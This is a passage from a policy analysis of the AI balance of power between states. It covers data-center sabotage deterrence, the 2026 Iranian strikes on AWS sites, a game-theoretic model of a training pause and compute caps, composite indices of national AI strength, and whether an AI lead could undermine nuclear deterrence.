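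Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could do more than slow AI down. Researchers would keep finding more efficient methods and chips would keep improving, so a state might eventually train a dangerous model on many small sites, with no large data center for its rivals to hit. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this, since they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want governments to use that time to agree on inspections. Whether that answers the objection depends on how quickly rivals could agree.

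MAIM faces a harder problem if defenses against hacking improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a project could use large numbers of AI agents to find and fix its own security flaws. Rivals would then have little left to threaten except missile strikes, and a government that wrongly believed a particular building held the decisive training run might fire on it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend preparing more kinds of cyberattack so that nobody has to use missiles, but this works only if attackers stay ahead of defenders, and nobody has shown that they would.

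MAIM also requires governments to share the belief that superintelligence is a real danger. Otherwise they would have no reason to attack a rival's project, or to hold back their own for fear of attack. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while nobody has seen it. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Secret sabotage avoids some of this difficulty because it needn't start a war, but it can deter rivals only if they know the other side is able and willing to carry it out.

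These arguments concern a bid for dominance, so they apply unevenly to latent capacity. A European reserve built around a good-enough model would threaten nobody's survival and would give rivals little reason for a preventive attack. The largest American and Chinese clusters would give rivals more reason, because their owners could switch them from serving customers to training a new model without any change that a satellite would show. The faster they could switch, the less warning a rival would have and the stronger its reason to act on suspicion. Inspections could help, but only if inspectors could see what the chips were doing.

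### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran attacked data centers in 2026, but for a different reason from the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. On March 1, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS said the attacks damaged buildings, cut power and in some cases led to water damage from firefighting, according to *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

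More attacks followed. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes a reported strike on April 1, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards named American companies as targets. Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* reports that the Guards said they were aiming at data centers that supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran also threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates, but Clancy and Naugle report that it did not carry out the threat.

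In early March the disruption seemed limited and local. More than six months later, on September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, which relays Reuters, quotes AWS as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". An AZ, or availability zone, is a group of one or more data centers that should keep working when another group fails.

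AWS puts these zones some distance apart, but within 100 kilometers of each other. This protects customers well against accidents. If each of three zones had a 1 percent chance of failing in any month (an invented figure), and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together about once in a million months. But an enemy that can reach one zone can probably reach the other two, so the failures would be related and this calculation would not apply.

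Distance between regions gave better protection. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports AWS's statement that most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Data survived wherever a copy existed, as a model's weights would. The destroyed computing capacity was harder to replace. A state can move or bury its centrifuges, but a large data center is hard to hide and depends on cooling and power equipment that even a cheap drone can damage.

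The attacks therefore support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centers are exposed, but they are weak evidence for the rest of MAIM. Iran was already at war and was hitting cloud services in use, in two countries that had no nuclear weapons. It wasn't trying to stop anybody from building superintelligence, and its choice of targets doesn't show whether China or the United States would dare to strike a data center on the other's soil.

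Any state that hosts AI capacity near a likely enemy now has to consider the cost of protecting it. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for President Biden's National Security Council, saying that building more in the Middle East may mean "missile defense on data centers". Europe could protect a reserve more cheaply by spreading it across several countries and keeping copies of the weights offline, but this would slow training, because a large run needs its chips close together.

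## What happens to a balance if training stops and construction continues?

Rivals who fear each other's data centers could agree on limits instead of attacking them. Suppose the United States and China both stopped training more capable models but kept making chips and building data centers. The gap between their best models would stay the same, while their resources for training better ones grew. Fielded power would still change a little, because new data centers could run more copies of existing models and firms would learn to use them better. But with the gap between models fixed, only changes in latent power could affect how quickly one side could overtake the other.

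### A follower chasing a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models such a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. In the model, compute doubles every six months whether or not training continues. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. Research capacity, his term for what compute contributes to that speed, therefore doubles once a year.

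He measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader stops at 0 and the follower starts at about −0.058. The follower then advances according to

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

- F_B is the follower's capability, and dF_B/dt is its progress per month.
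- F is the leader's capability, which stays fixed during the pause.
- t is the number of months since the pause began.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research at the start for a model at level 0, about 0.0016 per month.
- γ is the growth rate of the follower's research capacity, about 0.058 per month, which doubles it in a year.
- φ(F_B)/φ(0) shows how much the follower's models speed up its research compared with a model at level 0. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
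- δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6 percent.

Diffusion here means knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, for example through published methods or distillation. On the first day, it provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. Its contribution shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, so it adds half as much once the gap has halved. Near the end, the follower depends almost entirely on its own research, which is much slower. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that was six months ahead.

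If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the ratio of catch-up time to the original lag would be

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is progress from diffusion divided by progress from own research at the moment the leader stops. When u is close to zero, the ratio is close to 1, and a follower six months behind needs about six months. When u is 3.9, the ratio is 2 and the follower needs 12.

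A follower that respects the pause for a year and then secretly starts training needs 8.61 months to catch up. If it waits two years, it needs 5.74 months. Its research capacity doubles in the first year, but its catch-up time falls by only 28 percent because some of its progress comes from diffusion, which doesn't grow with compute.

### When the agreement stops being worthwhile

Gan then asks how long both governments would prefer the agreement to a race. In his example, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it alone advances and is not exposed in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If monitoring exposes a secret program in time, the other side restarts and both get the racing payoff. Monitoring reduces each government's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against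 a secret program.

To deter cheating, m must be at least

ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

where w is the response window, the months in which the other side can still act. For a follower that cheats, the window equals its catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart, which the main example sets to zero. Each government gains 1.5 by cooperating rather than racing, so it will pay for m only up to 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9.

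| Month in which the follower starts secretly | Months it needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24 monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both governments would do better by racing.

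Deterrence in this example is also weak. The monitoring needed at the start would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time, which is just enough to make cheating no better than complying on average. Limiting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. On Gan's figures, that would cost more than three times what either side gains from the agreement, even on the first day.

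### Which results survive other assumptions?

Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The group thinks the American lead is about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the strength of diffusion to fit these judgments, so the 12 months are an input to his model, while the 8.61 and 5.74 months are results. The 81 percent share for diffusion also follows from the fit, and nobody has measured it.

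Gan stipulates the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the same four outcomes in the same order in describing the case for racing, but they warn readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond that order. Gan's closing date depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order, so it is much less secure than the ranking.

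His own tests show how far the date moves.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Development from level 0 to 1 takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |
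| The leader expects 60 percent of control after a race, not half | 2.9 |
| The time to answer a secret advance by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Both sides verify equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and gets no diffusion | Never |

Safety research helps because it makes the agreement more valuable to both sides without speeding up the follower. Gan also replaced the catastrophe risks in the payoffs with those from his model of AI development. This raised the risk of catastrophe in a race from 40 to 80 percent and lowered it under cooperation from 10 to 2.3 percent. Cooperation could then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race looked so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart training was not credible.

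Gan's main example may understate how quickly a follower like China could catch up, because it assumes the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but still lagged by six months, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China has roughly 14 percent as much AI compute as the United States. If research compute followed the same ratio, China would fall between two of Gan's intermediate cases. At the start, it would need 7.6 to 9.1 months to catch up, and cooperation would end between months 2.5 and 8. This is only a rough correction, because national totals are a poor guide to how much compute laboratories use for research.

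Gan's model probably also makes the timeline too short by assuming that compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples in a year. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute grew 2.6 times in one recent year. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause, since they could not use them to train better models. Gan's model leaves this out because it treats the growth of compute as given.

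Whatever the payoffs and the growth rate, the time the follower would need to catch up with a fixed frontier keeps falling toward zero, as long as it can do some research of its own and its research capacity keeps growing. A rival's latent power can therefore become more threatening while every measure of its models stays the same.

In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader while the leader is stopped. But the leader still reaches level 1 first, in month 39.6, because it progresses much faster after it restarts. The breakout therefore changes the balance only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack the leader's networks.

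### Breakout time as an agreed yardstick

Negotiators have used a response window as a target before. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at a year or more. Before the agreement, American officials estimated that time at two to three months. They thought a year would let them detect a rush to build a bomb and respond.

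The agreement reached that target by limiting latent power. Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. If the agreement had only banned weapons-grade uranium, Iran could have added centrifuges every year and shortened its breakout time without breaking the rules. A pause in AI training without a limit on compute has the same weakness. The Iranian limits were also temporary. Those on centrifuges were due to loosen after ten years and the cap on uranium was due to end after 15, but the United States withdrew in 2018, well before either date.

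A one-year target would be harder to apply to AI. Inspectors could count centrifuges and calculate roughly how much uranium the machines could enrich. They could count chips too, but catch-up time also depends on a laboratory's methods and on how much it learns from its rival, which are much harder to observe. Two governments could agree on the number of chips and still disagree about whether the follower needed five months or 12 to catch up.

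A fixed standard for detection would also fail as compute grew. Monitors who took ten months to find a secret program would be in time to stop one that started on the first day of the pause, but too late for one that started a year in. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart or other safeguards. Limiting compute would address the cause more directly.

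### Capping chips as well as training

If the follower's compute stopped growing, γ in the equation would be zero. With Gan's other values unchanged, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. A cap on compute imposed after a year of growth would also stop catch-up time from falling, but would hold it at a little over ten months, so a cap works better the earlier it starts.

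The effect of a limit depends on what it covers. A limit on the number of chips or on electrical power would still let compute grow as companies replaced old chips with better ones. A limit on data centers alone would let chips pile up in warehouses, but a cheater would then need a year or two to build somewhere to run them, and satellites might spot the construction.

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal, Plan A, would mostly let compute grow. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research organization that broadly supports the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 under a US-Chinese deal, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes runaway AI progress about five times faster, so a 100-fold increase would make it about 25 times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033,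 development that would have taken a year without the added compute could take about two weeks. Gan assumes a weaker effect, with a 100-fold increase making research ten times faster.

Plan A is meant to contain the danger by letting each side destroy the other's compute. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because the rival would destroy that government's data centers in return. A cheater could also copy its model weights elsewhere before the strike. To keep the cheater from rebuilding quickly, the other side would have to destroy its chip factories and robots too, which by then could make up much of the physical economy.

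Forethought suggests starting with the opposite policy, a ban on new compute and new fabs, while developers slowly improve their software. Governments could lift the ban later if it proved a mistake, but they would be very reluctant to demolish data centers already built. Forethought acknowledges two serious drawbacks to the ban. With plenty of compute, developers can use very large models that write out their reasoning in readable text, and these are easier to check than smaller models that reason in a form people can't read. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than better hardware does. Forethought is unsure which policy is safer overall, and it favors starting with a ban mainly because that would be much easier to reverse.

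Hidden chips would matter more under a cap. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be a minor worry if the world's compute grew 100-fold, but they could be a large part of China's total if compute were capped near the 2025 level. A cap would therefore require a very accurate count of existing chips. Critics of Plan A have compared chip tracking to a "global panopticon", an objection that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes.

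Other proposals would change how companies use their chips. The AI Futures Project suggests the American government could require AI companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also prefer to move resources away from the riskiest research if it crosses agreed danger thresholds, and they call broad bans on new data centers poorly reasoned. Both approaches would keep existing AI useful and cost companies less than a ban. But neither would reduce latent power, because companies could return the same chips to training once the rule ended.

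The two governments would also disagree about where to set a cap. A cap at current levels would preserve the American advantage in chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, adds that China is expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States, so even a general slowdown would hold China back just as that advantage began to matter.

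Letting compute grow under Plan A would narrow the gap between the United States and China. Forethought reports that the US share of the world's compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. China has more reason to accept these terms than a freeze, but the United States has less. The narrower gap would also make the pause harder to enforce, because in Gan's model, the closer a follower's compute is to the leader's, the less time there is to respond if the follower cheats.

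## At which layer should a balance of AI power be measured?

Negotiators who bargain over shares of the world's compute are measuring the balance of AI power by compute. Other observers would measure it by each country's best model, the industry and electricity behind its chips, or how widely it uses AI. The United States and China each lead at some layers, so the choice of measure can determine which country ranks ahead.

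### Four measures and their supporters

People who expect a single breakthrough to settle the contest judge the balance by who has the best model. Rendall and colleagues name Leopold Aschenbrenner and Nick Bostrom among the writers who have argued that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 also treated arriving first as the goal. This view assumes that a better model quickly gives its owner a large advantage and that rivals can't copy it in the meantime. Skeptics cited by Rendall and colleagues reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone benefits, and that spies could make any lead short-lived.

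CNAS (2025) emphasizes installed compute. It argues that access to compute will play a decisive role in whether the United States leads the world in AI, and that the country that deploys the most compute worldwide will gain leverage over the rules for using it. The premise is that the same scarce chips train the next model and run the current one. But China has come within a year of the frontier with about a tenth of the world's compute, so a large advantage in chips has produced a much smaller one in models. Estimates of national compute also differ by source. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology that gives China 39 percent of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31 percent. Epoch AI estimates about 10 percent for China and 72 percent for the United States.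 The two sources probably define AI compute differently, since smuggling is too small to explain the gap.

*Tech Edge*, a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026), makes a case for industrial depth. It says the United States controls 90 percent of AI chip markets but has lost much of the manufacturing capacity it would need to build at scale, and depends on rivals for critical materials. It also argues that strengths in different technologies compound. Processed rare earths go into chipmaking, for example, and chips make AI models possible. Industrial depth is a suitable measure for a long contest, in which both sides have to keep replacing and expanding what they use. The best objection is that a surplus of one input can't make up for a lack of another. China, for example, has had plenty of electricity for years but still lacks chips.

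Ding's work on the spread of technologies and Horowitz's on military innovation support measuring AI power by use. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) similarly describes a shift from a race for the best model and the most compute to a broader contest between economic and political systems. If both sides can get good models, the one whose firms and armed forces use them better should gain more. However, a country can use AI widely while controlling very little of it. A state that ran its ministries on American models would score well on use, but Washington could cut off its access.

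### Clancy and Naugle's measure

Clancy and Naugle combine compute with a count of models. They compare AI with combat air power, in which a small fleet of recent fighters can beat a larger fleet of old ones. Their score for a country consists of four numbers:

- its total compute in zettaFLOPS, where one zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations per second
- the number of frontier models it has in the newest generation
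- the number it has across the last three generations
- the number it has across all generations

Foreign models count if the country can obtain them. Two further ratios measure independence: the share of the compute that the country itself controls, and the share of the models in each generation that are its own.

Clancy and Naugle rate an H100 at 4 petaFLOPS, or 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents in the United States come to 48 zettaFLOPS, and China's 2 million come to 8 zettaFLOPS. The conversion adds no information, because it multiplies both chip counts by the same number. Actual output would be much lower. Their supplement assumes that chips used for inference run at 40 percent of capacity, and that slow memory then cuts their output to about 10 percent of that. If all the chips did inference, the United States would deliver about 1.9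 zettaFLOPS and China about 0.3. The real gap could be wider, since many Chinese chips use slower memory.

The count of models is the weaker half of the measure. An air force with 200 fighters can fly more of them at once than one with 50, but a state needs only one good model, because it can copy that model onto every chip it has. The count therefore ranks a country with five similar models above a rival with one model that is better than all five. Published weights also let almost any government add the same models to its total. There is no agreed definition of a generation. Clancy and Naugle assume that five frontier models start a new one, and say they chose the number arbitrarily.

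They call the whole measure notional, but it is still useful for separating how much AI a country has from how much it controls. It describes a single date, so it doesn't show how fast either country is adding compute. It also doesn't show whether anybody is using the models well.

### How composite indices choose a leader

Composite indices combine many indicators into one score. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe a Stanford index of 36 countries. They first put each of its 42 indicators on a common scale:

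x = 100 × (raw value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The index averages its indicators into eight pillars, such as research, economy and infrastructure, and then averages the pillars. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the index uses the median. Users can change the weights with sliders.

The index gives the leading country on each indicator a score of 100, so China's score can fall in a year when China improves if the leader improves more. Apart from models, the index measures little that is relevant to the four positions. Its infrastructure pillar covers semiconductor exports, supercomputers and internet speed, but not electricity or AI data centers. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the share of businesses that use AI but left it out because the surveys covered too few countries.

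The table compares two editions of the Stanford index with two other indices. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* gives the scores from the 2025 edition. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025) compares China and the United States and ranks regions within China. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* is an opinion piece in the trade press, so it carries less authority, but it shows how much the result can change when different components are chosen.

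| Index | What goes into the score | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 data, in Fattorini and colleagues | Eight pillars, including research, economy, infrastructure and public opinion | 70.1 | 40.2 |
| Stanford, 2024 data, in NDTV | Fewer indicators, in seven pillars | 78.6 | 37.0 |
| *Quantifying the AI Gap* | Seven dimensions, including technical performance, talent and governance | 68.1 | 59.4 |
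| Fierce Network | Six equal parts, including utilities, connectivity, compute and deployment | 88.7 (tenth) | 96.0 (first) |

The American lead in the Stanford index grew from 30 to 42 points between editions. Part of the change may come from the method, because the 2025 edition cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. Dividing by population changes the order, with Luxembourg at 46.8, Singapore at 43.7 and the United States at 27.3, according to AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*. That ranking might help a small country judge its own policies, but it is almost useless for measuring the balance of power. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts 90 percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI in the United States and China.

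Which country leads can depend on how much weight each layer gets. In a simple example with two layers, the leading country in each layer scores 100 and the other gets its proportional share. The United States scores 100 for compute and China 14, while China scores 100 for electricity and the United States at most 50. Using 50 for the US electricity score, the United States leads 75 to 57 if compute gets half the weight, and China leads 79 to 63 if compute gets a quarter. The two countries tie when compute gets about 37 percent.

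Weights affect which country ranks first only when different countries lead on different components. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* from Harvard's Belfer Center covers 25 countries and five technology sectors. Semiconductors count for 35 percent, AI for 25, biotechnology for 20, space for 15 and quantum technology for 5, according to Chronicle India's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*. The United States leads in all five, so it would rank first under any sector weights, though different weights within each sector could change that. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *US Still Ahead of China in Tech Race* notes that the index gives considerable weight to funding, an American strength that trackers of research output leave out.

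A weighted average also lets spare electricity make up for missing chips, although a data center needs both. SCSP's *Standardized Framework* charts five separate scores for each technology, so readers can see where a country is weak. Separate scores are more useful to a government deciding what to build or restrict, but they don't show how long a strength at one layer takes to become usable at another.

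### Two states and a lead time

The conversion formula can add that information. Suppose State A has 100 units of AI power in use, such as gigawatts of working data centers, and adds 20 a year. State B has 40 and adds 15 a year. B also has an industry that will produce another 60 a year once a two-year lead time has passed. If nothing is lost in conversion, then after T years

F_A(T) = 100 + 20T

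F_B(T) = 40 + 15T + 60 × max(0, T − 2)

B's new industry starts to deliver after two years, when A leads by 70 units. B then adds 75 units a year while A adds 20, so the gap closes by 55 a year and B overtakes A after 2 + 70/55, or about 3.3 years. If the industry takes four years to deliver, A's lead grows to 80 units and B overtakes after about 5.5 years.

| Year | A | B, two-year lead time | B, four-year lead time |
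|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 120 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 160 | 145 | 85 |
| 4 | 180 | 220 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 295 | 175 |
| 6 | 220 | 370 | 250 |

An analyst who counted only what was in use would see A's lead grow for two years and then disappear within 15 months. One who counted only yearly output, including the new industry's, would call B the stronger state from the start and be wrong for more than three years.

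Obsolescence favors the state with the larger output. Suppose that everything in use loses 30 percent of its value each year because newer systems do more with the same electricity. Then

dF/dt = y − kF

- F is the power in use, at its current value.
- y is yearly output.
- k is the rate of decline, 0.357 for a loss of 30 percent a year.

After two years, A's original 100 units are worth 49. B now overtakes A after about 2.6 years, or 4.4 with the longer lead time. Obsolescence hurts B instead if its factories make outdated equipment. Huawei's chips have about a seventh of the rated performance of Nvidia's. If each unit from B's new industry did a seventh of the work, and units in use kept their value, B would need almost 22 years to overtake A.

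In a war in the second year, A would have 120 to 140 units and B would have 55 to 70, giving A an advantage of about two to one. If A won before the year ended, B's new industry would contribute nothing. If both states survived and kept building until the fourth year, B would be ahead. A could also attack the new industry. Destroying half of it would delay the point at which B overtakes A from 3.3 years to 4.8, and if A destroyed all of it, B would fall further behind every year.

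| Change to the example | B overtakes after |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years |
| Lead time of four years | 5.5 years |
| Everything in use loses 30 percent of its value a year | 2.6 years |
| New output does a seventh of the work | 21.6 years |
| War destroys half the new industry in the second year | 4.8 years |
| War destroys all of it | Never |

In the example, A also has a reason to start a war early, because its advantage falls from 2.5:1 at the start to 1.1:1 in year three. Japan's leaders faced a similar decline in December 1941.

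### Matching the layer to the horizon

An analyst facing a decision whose consequences will arrive within H years should count what is already in use and every layer that can be converted to use in less than H years. Layers that take longer can be ignored, however large they are, because they will add nothing in that time.

| Horizon | What to measure | What a rival can observe | What it must infer |
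|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis of weeks | Systems in use, and chips a government can reassign at once | Released models, large data centers | Unreleased models, how well units use AI, whether companies would cooperate |
| Contest of a few years | Installed compute, chip output, data centers and power plants under construction | Construction sites, cooling equipment, company sales | Smuggled chips, factory yields, what the chips are running |
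| Rivalry of decades | Electricity, fabs, manufacturing, education, spread of AI through the economy | Power generation, exports, new factories | Spare capacity, future policy, how well firms will adapt |

The rule fits France in 1940 and Iraq in 1991, which both lost before they could turn their latent power into fielded power. It also fits the Second World War as a whole, in which prewar GDP predicted aircraft output much better in 1944 than in 1942.

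But the rule only sets an upper limit on what a state will have, since a state may choose not to convert its wealth into forces, as Japan did during the Cold War. The rule also depends on knowing the lead time, which American planners underestimated before the Second World War. In the two-state example, a two-year error in the lead time moves the predicted date of overtaking by more than two years.

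A government seldom knows its horizon either, but it can put a probability on each possible one. Suppose, for illustration, that a decisive crisis has a 10 percent chance of starting in any given year. The chance that it starts before B overtakes A at 3.3 years is then 29 percent, so B's industry deserves most of the attention. If the yearly chance is 30 percent, the chance of a crisis before B overtakes A rises to 69 percent, and A's fielded power matters more.

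AI makes the short horizon especially hard to judge. A government worried about a crisis next month needs to know what AI is doing for a rival's army, and that layer is much harder to see than power plants and data centers. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, discussed this on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy pointed out that other states might not notice if American agencies used better AI to analyze intelligence they already collect, but would notice new missile defenses or sensors spread across the ocean and have time to respond.

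### Could an early lead close the later horizons?

Choosing which layer to measure by the time horizon assumes that the rivalry will still be undecided when that horizon arrives. An early lead in AI might settle it sooner. The leader's models could speed up its own development so much that nobody catches up, or they could let it disarm its rivals. A rivalry expected to last decades would then be decided within a few years, and only the best model and the compute behind it would matter.

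The two-state example can show how strong the effect on development would have to be. Let each unit in use help its owner produce s further units a year, and let B copy a share d of the gap each year. After B's industry starts to deliver,

dD/dt = (s − d) × D − 55

where D is A's lead in units. If s − d is 0.2, B overtakes after 4.3 years instead of 3.3. If it is about 0.38 or more, B never does, because A's lead in year two already produces as much each year as B gains from its larger industry. With a four-year lead time, 0.26 is enough. The dispute is therefore about whether AI speeds up its own development faster than knowledge leaks to rivals.

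Nobody has measured s directly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. Both are forecasts, but Rendall and colleagues say the heavy use of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the process.

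The best open-weight models have so far stayed within several months of the best closed ones, which suggests that leaks have kept pace with advances in closed models. If American models were already giving their developers a runaway advantage, that lag would probably be growing. The lag is weaker evidence about future systems that could do research on their own.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that an AI lead would let a state disarm or dominate a nuclear-armed rival. They argue that a state whose nuclear forces can still retaliate after an attack (a secure second strike) can limit what even a much stronger opponent does to it, so disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who has more resources than on who is willing to run greater risks. The United States has about 15 times Russia's economic output, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's,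 yet Washington struggles to make Russia or North Korea give up anything they consider vital.

An AI leader would have to remove that ability to retaliate, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani examine three ways to do it:

- It could find and destroy all the rival's weapons at once. AI might help most against missiles on trucks, by searching satellite images, but the rival could respond with decoys or netting over roads. Submarines are harder to find, and one that escaped might carry as many as 200 warheads.
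- It could disable the networks through which leaders order a launch. Cyberattacks are the biggest uncertainty here. But some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, and British submarines carry sealed instructions in case the government has been destroyed.
- It could shoot down the missiles. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but attackers can build more decoys cheaply. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles and could not stop Russia's.

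The leading state could not test such an attack in advance, so it would be risking its own cities. Many of the countermeasures are also simple, so the defender would not need equally good AI. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues instead that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. Part of the disagreement is about how much success is enough. Some strategists think destroying 90 percent of a rival's weapons would achieve nothing useful, because the rest would still be devastating. Others see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If they are right, a lead in AI could matter well before it was complete.

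The closest historical test is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union built its own bomb in 1949. Winter-Levy says American leaders believed the public would not accept a preemptive nuclear attack and did not want to start another war. This single case shows that a state can lose an early lead without using it against its rival, though it can't show that every future leader would be as restrained.

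In the two-state example, A could go to war to destroy B's new industry and stop B from ever overtaking it, but if B had a secure second strike, A would risk nuclear retaliation against its own cities. Nuclear weapons therefore help deter the United States and China from using force to prevent a later shift in power between them, which makes industrial depth worth measuring. A might still slow B down through secret sabotage without provoking retaliation.

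This protection could weaken if AI improved faster than other states could adapt. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a usable advantage with how fast threatened states protect their weapons. If the advantage came within weeks or months, there could be a dangerous period before countermeasures were in place. Even then, he expects armed forces to take much longer to test a new capability and change their plans than engineers take to invent it, though he calls the length of that delay unknowable.
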